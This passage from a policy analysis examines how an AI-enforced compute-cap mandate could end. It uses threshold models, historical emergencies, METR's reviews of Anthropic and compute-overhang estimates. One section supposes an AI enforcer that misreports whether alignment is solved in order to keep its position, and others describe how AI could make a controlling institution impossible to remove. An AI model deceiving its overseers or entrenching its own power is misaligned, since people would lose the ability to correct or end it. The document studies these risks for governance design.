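The table uses *V* = 1 and *L* = 9. The last column assumes that the risk falls continuously at 10 percent a year from a high starting level.

| Private gain from staying, *b* | Probability of safety the holder requires | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.50 | 16 years early |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 4 years early |
| 0 | 0.90 | On time |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 7 years late |
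| 0.9 | 0.99 | 23 years late |
| 1 | 1 | Never |

When *b* reaches 1, the holder gains as much from staying as the public would gain from a safe exit, and no evidence is enough to make it leave. This happens at *b* = *V*, whatever the size of *L*.

A fairly small private gain can be enough to keep the holder in power for ever if it cares little about outsiders. Suppose a coalition contains a tenth of the world's people and counts only their interests. *V* falls to 0.1 and *L* to 0.9, so the coalition's threshold without a private gain is still 0.90, but a private gain of 0.1 would now stop it from ever giving up power.

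Other states can't infer the holder's motives from its threshold. A holder with *b* = 0.5 requires 95 percent confidence, but so does a disinterested judge who thinks a failed exit would do 19 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. A charter could fix the threshold before anyone takes power, but the holder could still skew its estimate of *s*.

A holder that profits from leaving has a negative *b* and errs by leaving too early. Britain was in this position in Iraq, where it wanted to cut its costs. A coalition might be too, if it paid for the enforcement while its own companies waited to train their next models. But if the charter let the coalition exempt those companies, staying would give them a monopoly and *b* would become positive.

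### Evidence, definitions, blame and belief

The holder can also influence what everyone else believes about *s*. It knows which training runs the enforcer has blocked and decides which studies to publish. Suppose the danger has passed, but each of 20 honest studies a year has an independent 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is 88 percent. The holder could publish only the alarming results and so report danger in most years without falsifying anything. To interpret the published results, outsiders would need to know how many studies the holder had started.

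Even when the evidence that a condition has been met is too strong to dispute, the power holder can redefine the condition. Bosnia's rule-of-law objective expanded in this way, and an "alignment" objective could too, because the word has many meanings. Finke would require the parties' agreement to any later conditions, because a new organisation setting them alone might make them too strict or too lax. This helps only if the holder can't write the conditions and then outvote everyone else.

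Officials with nothing to gain from power may still fear blame. If they end the restrictions and a disaster follows, everyone will know who made the decision. If they wait a year too long, the people they harm may never find out, such as patients who die before an AI-designed treatment arrives. Suppose blame adds a personal loss *B* to a failed exit. The threshold becomes

(*L* + *B*) / (*V* + *L* + *B*),

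which is 0.95 when *B* is 10 and 0.99 when *B* is 90. It never reaches 1, so strong enough evidence can overcome a fear of blame, whereas it can't overcome a private gain as large as *V*.

The holder may also sincerely believe that the world still needs it. Vermeule illustrates self-serving bias with local tennis tournaments, where players in the early rounds call the balls on their own side of the net. Each has a reason to be fair, because the opponent can retaliate with bad calls. But the bias affects even players who are trying to cooperate, and the calls get worse near the end of the match, when there is less time to retaliate. The holder alone decides when to end its mandate, and, as with the last call of a match, others have little chance to retaliate afterwards.

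### The reverse veto

The UN Security Council's sanctions on Iraq show how a voting rule can turn one member's bias into the whole Council's policy. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. After the war, *Resolution 687 (1991)* kept the ban on Iraqi exports in place until the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council had to review its restrictions on Iraq's imports every 60 days, but they would continue unless it decided otherwise.

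A UN Security Council decision of this kind needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Any permanent member could therefore keep the sanctions in force, even if the other 14 members voted to end them. The legal scholar David Caron described this problem in 1993, and it became known as the "reverse veto". The same rule applied to the UN observers on the Iraq-Kuwait border. *Resolution 689 (1991)* allowed their mission to end "only by a further decision of the Council", although it required a review every six months.

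The conditions were also vague. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, pointed out that Resolution 687 mentioned compliance with "all other relevant resolutions". Some Council members took these to include a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which had no precise criteria for compliance. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, openly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq then had less reason to cooperate with inspectors, and it stopped the following year.

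The sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had hidden so much that the Council had good reason to doubt this at the time, but keeping the sanctions too long did great harm. Gordon (2024), in *The legacy of the UN Security Council sanctions on Iraq*, lists lasting malnutrition, deaths from poor medical care and the disappearance of the middle class. She attributes much of the damage to how deeply the sanctions had become embedded in bureaucracies.

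The Council's practice then changed, and Oette (2002) wrote in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* of "the end of unlimited sanctions". In 2000 the Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, and Uppsala University's *Terminated sanctions* records that it ended in 2001. Sanctions on Liberia in 2001 also had a time limit. Members that wanted to extend such sanctions had to find nine votes and avoid a veto. A single permanent member could therefore end them by vetoing an extension, whereas it could previously prolong sanctions by vetoing their termination.

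The two default rules can also conflict within one policy. The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no general end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, so the panel closed while the sanctions remained legally in force. Under an AI mandate, the equivalent would be a compute cap that continued after the body overseeing the enforcer had lapsed.

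To see what each voting rule does in the threshold model, suppose five members have private gains of −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, which give them thresholds of 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.

| Rule | Probability of safety at which the restrictions end |
|---|---|
| They continue until all five agree to end them | They never end |
| They lapse unless all five agree to renew them | 0.85 |
| Three of the five decide | 0.90 |

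Under a unanimity rule, the member with the most extreme interest in the default decides. A majority reaches the disinterested threshold here because the members' biases happen to cancel out, which they wouldn't if most members profited from staying. The two-member council in MIRI's draft agreement would have a reverse veto. Finke points out a less obvious reverse veto. If the restrictions can end only after a particular state joins a global AI project, that state can prolong them by staying out.

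The UN Security Council has occasionally let someone else end its sanctions. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) calls this a "trigger termination". In 1995 the Council decided that an arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia would end a set time after the UN secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton Agreement. Anyone could check whether they had signed, and the embargo ended in 1996. In 1999 the Council decided that some sanctions on the Taliban would end once the secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. American forces killed him in 2011, which made the condition impossible to meet as written. Drafters of an AI charter could make the same mistake by making the mandate's end depend on a research programme that later closes.

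Galbraith argues that an easier exit can make hesitant governments more willing to approve a measure. She thinks trigger terminations should usually require more than one state's decision, since a single state might act arbitrarily. That caution matters more for an AI mandate than for most sanctions, because a premature exit could be irreversible.

### When one AI is both enforcer and chief assessor

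An AI system could avoid some of these biases because it needs no salary and has no career to protect. But it may have goals it can pursue better while it controls enforcement, which would give it a *b* of its own.

The assessment would also be circular, because the AI would be judging the methods its developers had used to align it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that those methods work, and that the AI honestly reports success if they do. If they don't, its report depends on its goals. A misaligned AI that wants the restrictions lifted will also report success, so the report leaves the chance at 80 percent. A misaligned AI that wants to keep its position will ask for more time. A report of success would then be convincing, because only an aligned AI would make it, but if the AI were misaligned, the mandate would never end. People would have to know which way a misaligned AI would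 lie before they could interpret its report.

Human officials who suspect a cover-up can resign or leak documents. But if the AI enforcer collects the evidence, runs the tests and writes the summary, one flaw can affect all three. A panel of a thousand copies of the AI wouldn't help much, since they would probably share the flaw.

Using separate AI systems for enforcement and assessment would be safer, especially if different developers built them. But the two systems would also have to take orders from different authorities. Vermeule notes that American administrative law generally requires different staff to prosecute and to judge a case but exempts the heads of the agency, who can order an investigation and then decide the case themselves. A council that gave orders to both AI systems would likewise control both enforcement and assessment.

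Finnveden and colleagues describe a way to stop an AI's interpretation of its goals from drifting. Whenever the goals seem unclear, the institution starts up an unchanged copy of the original AI and asks it to decide. This could keep a power holder from gradually redefining "alignment is solved", although it would also preserve any misunderstanding the original AI had. If the copies disagreed, a cautious institution might choose an option it considered inferior but not catastrophic, which for an enforcer judging its own exit would usually mean staying.

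### Why an AI-enforced overstay might not end

Most holders that overstay eventually find staying too difficult or expensive. In the model, *b* is the holder's gains from staying minus its losses. Suppose a government gains 1.2 from its position but loses 0.9 through military spending, unrest and foreign pressure. Its *b* is 0.3, and it will leave once it is 93 percent sure that leaving is safe. If AI enforcement cuts the loss to 0.1, *b* rises to 1.1 and the government never leaves, even though its motives and evidence haven't changed.

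Finnveden and colleagues examine what has ended or changed past regimes and how much of that would still apply after AGI. Foreign intervention, for example, ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Outsiders can also undermine a regime by doing better than it does. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A worldwide mandate would have no outsiders, so nobody could point to a country that had lifted the cap and prospered.

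Leaders also die, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would last only four years longer, so ageing may matter less than it seems. AI systems needn't age, and an institution could keep copies in many places so that no accident or assassination destroyed them all.

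Coups and revolutions usually succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. An institution that used loyal AI systems for those jobs wouldn't depend on anyone's obedience. Watching for rebels could also become cheap. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year. They report that computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, which would bring the annual cost down to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone that closely.

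Aligning AI well enough to keep such an institution in place may be much easier than aligning it well enough to end the emergency. Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level AI would be enough to preserve the institution. That AI could also be slow and inefficient, because the institution could ban more competitive systems. A mandate holder might therefore become able to stay forever while truthfully reporting that nobody could yet align a superintelligence. It could make itself secure for a few decades, then extend that to centuries, without ever deciding to become permanent.

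Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which a coalition enforcing a compute cap might not have. They are less sure that AI systems' goals would stay fixed as the systems learned, and they mention a worldwide cyberattack as a possible threat.

The same technology could also make an exit more reliable. An institution that faithfully follows its original goals will stop when those goals require it, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways its founders had approved, such as by democratic vote. So whether AI enforcement makes an institution more likely to overstay its mandate than past governments were depends on what the founders write into the system before it becomes too strong to correct.

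### The case for letting the holder judge

Vermeule calls the rule against judging one's own case a misleading half-truth, because public institutions break it constantly, often for good reasons. Judges rule on the limits of their own power, and many agencies both investigate and decide the same cases. In 1975 the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them, partly because a ban on combining these roles would have disrupted too many agencies that worked well.

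Vermeule argues that designers should compare the biases of every available judge. Sometimes all of them have a stake, as they would with an AI mandate, since everyone on Earth would gain or lose from its ending. Independent bodies also tend to lose their independence. Vermeule cites evidence that American presidents typically control policy at "independent" agencies by the end of their first term, mainly through appointments. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the head of an independent commission that drew electoral districts. A company that wanted the mandate's cap lifted could try to choose the outside judge. A judge who would bear none of the consequences might also be reckless.

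Vermeule's most important argument for a mandate is that people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it, so excluding them may leave the decision to a fair judge who knows too little. We can use the model to weigh the gain in fairness against the loss of knowledge. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that ending the restrictions is safe, with *V* = 1 and *L* = 9 as before.

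| Judge | What the judge does | Average gain to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Holder that knows the truth, *b* = 0.5 | Leaves whenever it is safe | 0.80 |
| Disinterested outsider whose test is right 90% of the time | Leaves when the test says it is safe | 0.54 |
| Holder that knows the truth, *b* above 1 | Never leaves | 0 |

The outsider rightly ends the restrictions in 72 percent of cases and wrongly ends them in 2 percent. Its average gain is therefore 0.72 − (0.02 × 9), or 0.54. The moderately biased holder does better because bias changes its decision only when it is uncertain. The restrained states should prefer to let the holder judge if they think the chance that *b* is above 1 is less than about a third.

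That figure favors the holder too much. The outsider can test again next year, but a holder that refuses to leave may stay permanently. The calculation also assumes that the holder knows the truth, and nobody can yet tell whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence. If the holder's evidence is no better than the outsider's, nothing offsets the holder's bias.

The holder's expertise is also a better reason to hear its evidence than to give it the final decision. The holder may have to keep some of that evidence secret, because details of how to build dangerous AI could help someone attempt a breakout, but it could show the evidence to a few cleared outsiders. Vermeule's examples come mostly from a constitutional system in which voters, legislatures and courts can correct an institution that abuses its discretion. The holder of an AI mandate might face no such check, and its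 private gain is most likely to exceed *V* when nobody can make it leave.

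## Can independent reviewers decide whether the emergency is over?

An outside reviewer loses no powers when an emergency ends, but it may know too little to judge the danger or be unable to make the holder of the emergency powers accept its decision. Legislatures, courts and expert committees have all reviewed emergencies. They differ in what they may decide, what evidence they may see, and what happens if they find that the emergency is over.

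### Legislatures and the vote to renew

The United States adopted yearly renewal because presidents kept leaving old emergencies in force. In 1973 the Senate set up a committee that found four still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under this law an emergency lapses after a year by default. But the president can prevent the lapse by publishing a notice, without a vote in Congress.

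Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a deportation case, that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress changed the law to comply, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress could not override either veto.

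The oldest emergency on the Brennan Center's list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Presidents of both parties have renewed it, most recently in November 2025 according to the list, which runs to June 2026. President Carter declared a second emergency over Iran in April 1980 to restrict trade and travel. When the crisis ended in January 1981, he revoked the restrictions but left the second emergency in effect.

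The Preamble's figure of 48 emergencies makes the American system look worse than it is. Presidents need an emergency declaration to impose many economic sanctions, so most of the 48 are long-running sanctions programmes that Congress is content to leave alone. Even so, one emergency has lasted more than 46 years despite a one-year limit, because the official who uses the powers also renews them.

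Congress also has no test to apply when it does vote, since American law has never defined an emergency, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that both Congress and the courts should restrain the president. Congress could do much of this itself because it is the main source of the president's emergency powers (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). One popular reform would end each emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. The president would then need about half the Senate to continue an emergency, whereas opponents now need two thirds to end one.

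South Africa's constitution already combines time limits with court review. The apartheid government ruled under repeated emergencies in the 1980s, and section 37 was written to make that impossible. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time and only after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of all members, or 201 of 400 votes, and later ones need 60 percent, or 240 votes. Any competent court may rule on the validity of the declaration, an extension or a measure taken under it.

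The government avoided these votes when COVID-19 arrived. In March 2020 it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without asking the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted just over two years, during which section 37 would have required about eight votes. Using the disaster law was partly sensible, because it gave the government weaker powers and did not let it suspend constitutional rights. But it also shows how a holder can avoid a strict review clause by exercising its power under another name. The charter of an AI mandate would need to put every restriction on training under the same review, whatever the holder calls it.

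### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) took South Africa's idea further after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Emergency Constitution*, he proposed that the executive should be able to act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later period 80 percent, so about a fifth of the legislature could eventually end the emergency. Ackerman expected legislators to approve almost anything straight after an attack, and wanted extensions to become harder as the panic faded.

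Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to talk of leaving the ordinary constitution behind in times of peril. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that legislators who are too frightened or too loyal to the president to end an emergency are unlikely to pass a law that forces them to end it, or to stick to such a law in the next crisis. Vermeule's objection is weaker for an AI mandate whose founders need other states' consent. Before the enforcer starts work, those states can refuse to cooperate unless the charter includes the rising majorities, though they may have nothing to bargain with afterwards.

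A more serious problem is that the danger from AI might not fade. Suppose a council of 100 states votes on the mandate while alignment is unsolved, and 75 members correctly believe that the danger remains. The mandate would survive the 70 percent vote but fail the first 80 percent vote, about six months after it began. The 25 states that ended it might include those most ready to race. Making each step last two years instead of two months would only delay the mandate's end. Support would probably fall anyway, because members would see little to fear while the cap was working.

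Ackerman's proposal for oversight applies better to an AI mandate. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The restrained states could similarly choose what to investigate and whom to question, even if the mandate holder's allies outvoted them on everything else.

### Courts: the emergency and the measures

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can suspend some rights during a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Judges therefore have to decide whether there is an emergency and whether it justifies what the government is doing.

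In 2001 Britain began to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial or time limit if it couldn't deport them. Some of the men held at Belmarsh prison challenged this, and nine Law Lords, then the country's highest judges, ruled on the case in December 2004. Eight accepted, some with doubts, that there was an emergency. They had not read the secret evidence, because the government chose not to show it to them. The ninth, Lord Hoffmann, thought that terrorism did not threaten the life of the nation.

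The Law Lords still ruled against the government, by eight to one. British suspects could be just as dangerous, but the government wasn't detaining them. It also let foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, where they could have continued to plot. Detention could hardly be strictly necessary if the government managed without it in these cases. The judges could reach this conclusion without knowing how great the threat was.

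The Law Lords quashed the order that had suspended the right to liberty and declared the detention law incompatible with the Convention. Such a declaration doesn't cancel an Act of Parliament, so most of the men remained in detention until March 2005. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and could also apply to British citizens. The emergency continued despite the detainees' win, and its powers now covered more people.

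In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs without deciding whether trade deficits were an emergency. It held that the emergency law he had used does not authorise tariffs.

The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the European court, did reject a government's emergency. Army officers had seized power in Greece in April 1967 and suspended rights, saying that they were preventing a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case. The Commission heard dozens of witnesses and asked four questions:

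- Was the danger actual or imminent?
- Did it affect the whole nation?
- Did it threaten the organised life of the community?
- Were normal measures plainly inadequate?

Unlike the Law Lords, a majority of the Commission rejected the government's claim, concluding in 1969 that there had been no such emergency. Greece then withdrew from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, that December, and military rule lasted until 1974.

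International judges have usually given governments wide discretion to decide whether an emergency exists, but are stricter about the measures governments take in response. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some courts deferred to governments and others resisted. *The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi, 2021) distinguishes resistance based on fundamental rights from resistance based on democracy.

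A court could review an AI mandate's measures much as the Law Lords did. Suppose the coalition caps everyone's training at 10²⁴ FLOP but lets its own companies exceed the cap to build commercial products. Judges wouldn't need to know how hard alignment is to see that the cap can't be strictly necessary if the coalition ignores it for profit. They could make the coalition obey its own rule, which would also reduce its private gain from staying in power. But they could do this for decades without asking whether the mandate should end, and the coalition might respond as Parliament did, by restricting more people.

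### Experts who advise

The World Health Organization uses committees of experts to review international health emergencies. The committees advise its director-general, who decides when an emergency begins and ends. An emergency has no expiry date, but the director-general's recommendations to governments lapse after three months unless he renews them, so the experts have to meet regularly.

Independent review worked fairly well for COVID-19. The WHO director-general declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023, the day after the emergency committee's fifteenth meeting. The virus was still circulating, but the committee thought governments could manage it as a long-term problem. An AI mandate could end on a similar judgment that the danger remains but ordinary institutions can handle it.

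The polio emergency has lasted much longer. WHO declared it in May 2014, and it was still in force in 2025, after more than 40 committee meetings. The committee's members gain little from prolonging it, but the goal is eradication, so while the virus survives anywhere they have a respectable reason to extend the emergency by another three months. A panel reviewing an AI mandate would have just as good a reason to extend it for as long as any alignment problem was unsolved.

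The director-general of the World Health Organization can also overrule its expert committee. In July 2022 the committee's members were nine to six against calling mpox an international emergency, and he declared one anyway. He was open about overruling them, so outsiders could judge his reasons, but the committee could do nothing more.

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has better access to evidence but no more power. The home secretary appoints the reviewer, usually a senior lawyer, who can read secret intelligence and question the officials who use the laws. The home secretary must lay the reviewer's reports before Parliament. Governments often accept the recommendations but don't have to. In 1987 Viscount Colville, who held an earlier version of the post, recommended abolishing the power to ban terrorism suspects from living in Great Britain, but the government kept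 it for another decade.

It is hard to tell from individual cases how much any of these reviewers shortens an emergency. Cross-country research is thin and mostly concerns another question. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Countries already in trouble are more likely to declare emergencies, so the emergencies may not have caused all of the added risk. The figure is a reason to worry about emergencies in general, but it doesn't show whether yearly votes, rising majorities or expert panels would end them sooner.

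### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A few outside reviewers already assess the danger from AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several threats from the company's models, including misalignment. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but acknowledges that it could be wrong if its models have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if they change suddenly as they get larger. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, of the misalignment assessment.

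In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, working only from the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

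Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer with only the public version would have been too reassured.

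A mandate holder, or a company that wanted the cap lifted, could easily misuse a finding like this. Under a compute cap, reviewers might truthfully report every year that the risk was low, but if it was low because the cap kept AI systems weak, lifting the cap would remove that protection. A charter should therefore ask reviewers whether the risk would stay low without the restrictions, which is a much harder question than the one METR answered.

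In November METR published two more documents, this time after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic defines itself and had updated since its previous report.

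Reviewers with better access may be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, and a mandate holder would share it, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

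METR's access has varied from one review to the next:

| Review | What METR could use |
|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage risk | Unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews |
| February to March 2026, on four companies | Internal models and non-public information |
| October 2026, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only |
| November 2026, on automated research | Extensive non-public data, most of the key evidence later redacted |

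METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) give the details of the earlier two. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since mid-October 2026 six METR staff have had nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

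Amodei has compared this arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. This seems too harsh a judgment of METR's work, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. In May METR (2026) found that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, so it expected changes to the public version. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, because nothing would have obliged Anthropic to stop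 if METR had concluded in October that the risk was high.

### What a reviewer of an AI mandate would need

A reviewer with real authority would first need evidence that wasn't selected by the mandate's holder. The Law Lords judged an emergency without seeing the secret material, and METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring because of a few withheld examples. The reviewer of a mandate should be able to see every blocked training run and every alignment study, including those the holder abandoned. It should also be able to publish most of what it learns. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists can then check the reviewer's reasoning and tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. A second group of reviewers with security clearance could check whatever has to stay secret.

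Access is of little use to reviewers who can't run their own tests. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. She therefore wants outside reviewers to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence, than like auditors checking a finished case. Under a mandate, they would need copies of the AI systems in question, chips to run them on, and AI assistants that the holder hadn't built. Six people with access to the holder's offices could not do this for the whole world. Even a well-equipped team would make the certification errors described earlier, so its findings should not be treated as certain.

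The reviewers also need jobs and funding that the holder can't take away. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term, so they don't have to seek reappointment. Reviewers of an AI mandate could also serve single terms, and the founders could put their salaries into a fund at the start. They should receive the full amount even if the mandate ends early, or they would have a financial reason to prolong it. Their authority should last as long as the restrictions do. Otherwise the holder could keep its powers after the reviewers' authority lapsed, much as UN sanctions on North Korea continued after the panel monitoring them expired.

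Finally, the mandate needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer refuses to approve an extension. If the restrictions lapse unless the reviewer approves, the holder can't keep the mandate by ignoring the reviewer. But this rule also ends the mandate when a review is inconclusive, which could be disastrous. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of judges, that there is an 80 percent chance that ending the restrictions is safe. A safe exit has a value of 1 and a failed one has a value of −9. When the reviewer reaches a conclusion, it is right 90 percent of the time, but some reviews are inconclusive.

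| Share of reviews that are inconclusive | Average gain if the restrictions lapse unless the reviewer finds danger | Average gain if they continue unless the reviewer finds safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 50% | −0.23 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the lapse rule ends the restrictions safely in 76 percent of cases and disastrously in 11 percent, so its average is 0.76 − (0.11 × 9) = −0.23. A permanent mandate averages 0. Automatic lapse is worse than a permanent mandate once more than about 35 percent of reviews are inconclusive, and with today's methods nearly all of them might be.

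The safer rule in the table has a weakness that the numbers don't include. If the restrictions continue after an inconclusive review, the holder can keep the mandate by hiding evidence. The reviewer should therefore distinguish scientific uncertainty from obstruction by the holder. The cap could stay in either case, but a holder that obstructs the review would lose something it values, such as its companies' exemptions, its use of the strongest AI systems, or control of the enforcer, which could pass to another member of the coalition.

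The penalty has to take effect without the holder's help, perhaps through hardware that makes the enforcer stop serving the holder unless the reviewer enters a key. Otherwise a holder could reject the reviewer after an adverse finding and stay in power, as the Greek officers did.

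## Does ending the restrictions restart the race they stopped?

A reviewer with all of these powers could decide when the restrictions end, but not what companies and governments do afterwards. A halt stops them from building dangerous AI but doesn't remove their ability or desire to build it, so they may start again once it ends. The danger of this restart race would depend on how much researchers have learned about alignment since the halt began, whether successor institutions work, and whether rivals still expect to gain by being first.

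A fixed date can arrive before any of this has changed. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thinks a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up governance that lowers the risk after the pause ends.

A mandate that ends when alignment is solved has a similar weakness, because solving alignment doesn't end the rivalry. Suppose a superintelligence will be safe only if a working alignment method exists and the first developer takes the time to use it. If the method has a 90 percent chance of working and a developer in a close race has a 60 percent chance of using it properly, the chance of a safe result is 54 percent. Research that makes the method 99 percent likely to work raises that chance only to 59 percent, while an institution that makes proper use 95 percent likely raises it to 86 percent. Rivalry would matter much less if the method took no extra time or computing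 power, but the drafters of a charter can't count on that.

### How much would build up in five years?

Compute overhang could make the restart faster than the original race. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, companies can immediately train with far more compute than anyone had before.

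Better software adds to this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers combine the two as "effective compute", the compute used in training multiplied by the saving from better algorithms and data. If hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, five years give

(4 × 3)⁵ = 248,832

times as much effective compute. If the mandate holds both to 1.2 times a year, the result is 1.44⁵, or about 6.

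The latest measurements suggest slower growth in hardware and possibly faster growth in software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's post from February gives a best guess of 10-fold annual growth for software, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

| Hardware growth per year | Software improvement per year | Effective compute after five years |
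|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 249,000 times |
| 2.6 | 2 | 3,800 times |
| 2.6 | 3 | 29,000 times |
| 2.6 | 10 | 12 million times |
| 2.6 | 50 | 37 billion times |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 6 times |

The uncertainty about software is much larger than the correction to hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make AI about three times cheaper to run each year, which isn't quite the same as making it cheaper to train. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. That rate is especially relevant to a country trying to catch up with a paused leader.

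### What the multiplication leaves out

Under a cap on training compute, better software would already have made AI more capable during the halt, so only the extra hardware would be left unused when it ended. The full product of the hardware and software gains would become available on the last day only if the mandate had banned training altogether while letting people develop new methods.

The two growth rates may also depend on each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. In its illustrative forecast, AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute growth slows. Epoch AI adds that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the software progress might not appear while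 large runs are banned.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, based on a count of the past innovations that researchers could have developed under various caps. Caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models of 2025 might have some effect. Relying on a mandate's compute cap to slow research as well would therefore be a considerable risk.

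One developer also could not use all the new hardware at once, because the chips belong to many companies and many of them are busy serving customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger projects take longer to build and deploy. The first large training run after a halt might still be much bigger than any before it, but it would use only part of the world's computing power.

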